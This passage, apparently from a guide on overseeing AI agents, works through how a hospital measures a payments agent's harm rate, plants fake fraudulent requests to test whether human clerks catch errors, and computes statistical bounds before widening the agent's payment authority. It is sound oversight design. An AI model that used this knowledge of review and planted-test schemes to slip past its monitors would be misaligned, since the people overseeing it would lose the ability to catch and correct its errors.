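Harm per thousand actions depends heavily on which actions the hospital counts. If the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, 400 of them payments, and wrong payments cost 500 euros a day, the harm is 50 euros per thousand tool calls but 1,250 euros per thousand payments. The rate per thousand payments is the better one to follow, because the rate per thousand tool calls would fall if the agent started looking up every order twice, even though the hospital would lose just as much money.

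*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separately measures the time to detect a failure, the time to recover from it, and how often rollbacks succeed. If the hospital discovers a duplicate payment after 20 days and corrects it in an hour, almost all of the delay is in detection, so checking payments against the bank statement daily would help more than speeding up refunds.

### Planting errors without spying on clerks

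A planted error is a request that looks real but triggers no action when approved, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. The hospital's harness can plant a fake request to change a supplier's bank account. If a clerk approves it, the screen should explain the error immediately. If the clerk decides to phone the supplier, the harness should reveal the test before the call, since the real supplier knows nothing about it.

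One planted error a day gives about 20 a month. If the clerks catch 14, their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. With four clerks, each would see only five errors, far too few to compare them. Repeating the same few forgeries would also teach clerks to recognise the test, so the hospital needs to vary them and add new ones from real attempts at fraud.

These records can become the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. A clerk can also make the review time look better just by waiting 30 seconds before pressing "approve", and clerks may hesitate to ask a colleague for help if a slow answer counts against them. The hospital should tell clerks what it records and that it plants errors. It should report results for the team as a whole and use them to change screens, workloads and shifts rather than anyone's pay.

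### When to widen or narrow the agent's freedom

Suppose the hospital wants to let the agent make some larger payments without approval, and clerks have checked *n* of its proposals for such payments without finding a bad one. If the true share of bad payments is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound that Retinraj uses:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

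For *n* = 300, the bound is about 1%. A lower error rate takes many more cases to establish:

| To support a rate below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |

In the earlier calculations, review broke even at 1 error in 100 for a 500-euro payment and 1 in 2,000 for a changed bank record. At 15 new suppliers and bank changes a day, collecting 6,000 cases would take 400 days, and the hospital would probably have changed its model by then. The hospital may never collect enough evidence to let the agent make these changes alone.

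The formula also assumes that the clerks would have noticed a bad payment. If they catch only 13.6% of bad payments, 300 apparently clean cases support a bound of about 7% instead of 1%. The cases must also be independent, and Retinraj warns that scenarios built from the same templates are not. Similarly, 300 invoices from one supplier are weak evidence about invoices from other suppliers.

The hospital must also fix the number of cases in advance. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 300 clean cases in a row, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will eventually pass. A plan that allows one error is fairer, but needs about 473 cases.

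Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act on their own. The hospital could raise the 2,000-euro limit to 2,500 for long-standing suppliers if the record is long enough, the cumulative limit caps the possible loss, and errors are detected quickly. It should expand the agent's permissions for one kind of action at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a new problem.

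Narrowing should need much less evidence:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong account | Holds all similar payments until somebody finds the cause |
| A duplicate payment appears | Turns off automatic payment retries |
| The model or a tool changes | Returns the affected actions to the trial period |
| Clerks miss more planted errors | Reduces the number of requests per clerk |

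When review is poor, as in the last row, lowering the payment limit sends more requests to clerks who are already missing errors, even though it seems cautious. Until review improves, the hospital would do better to pause the riskiest payments and let some invoices wait.
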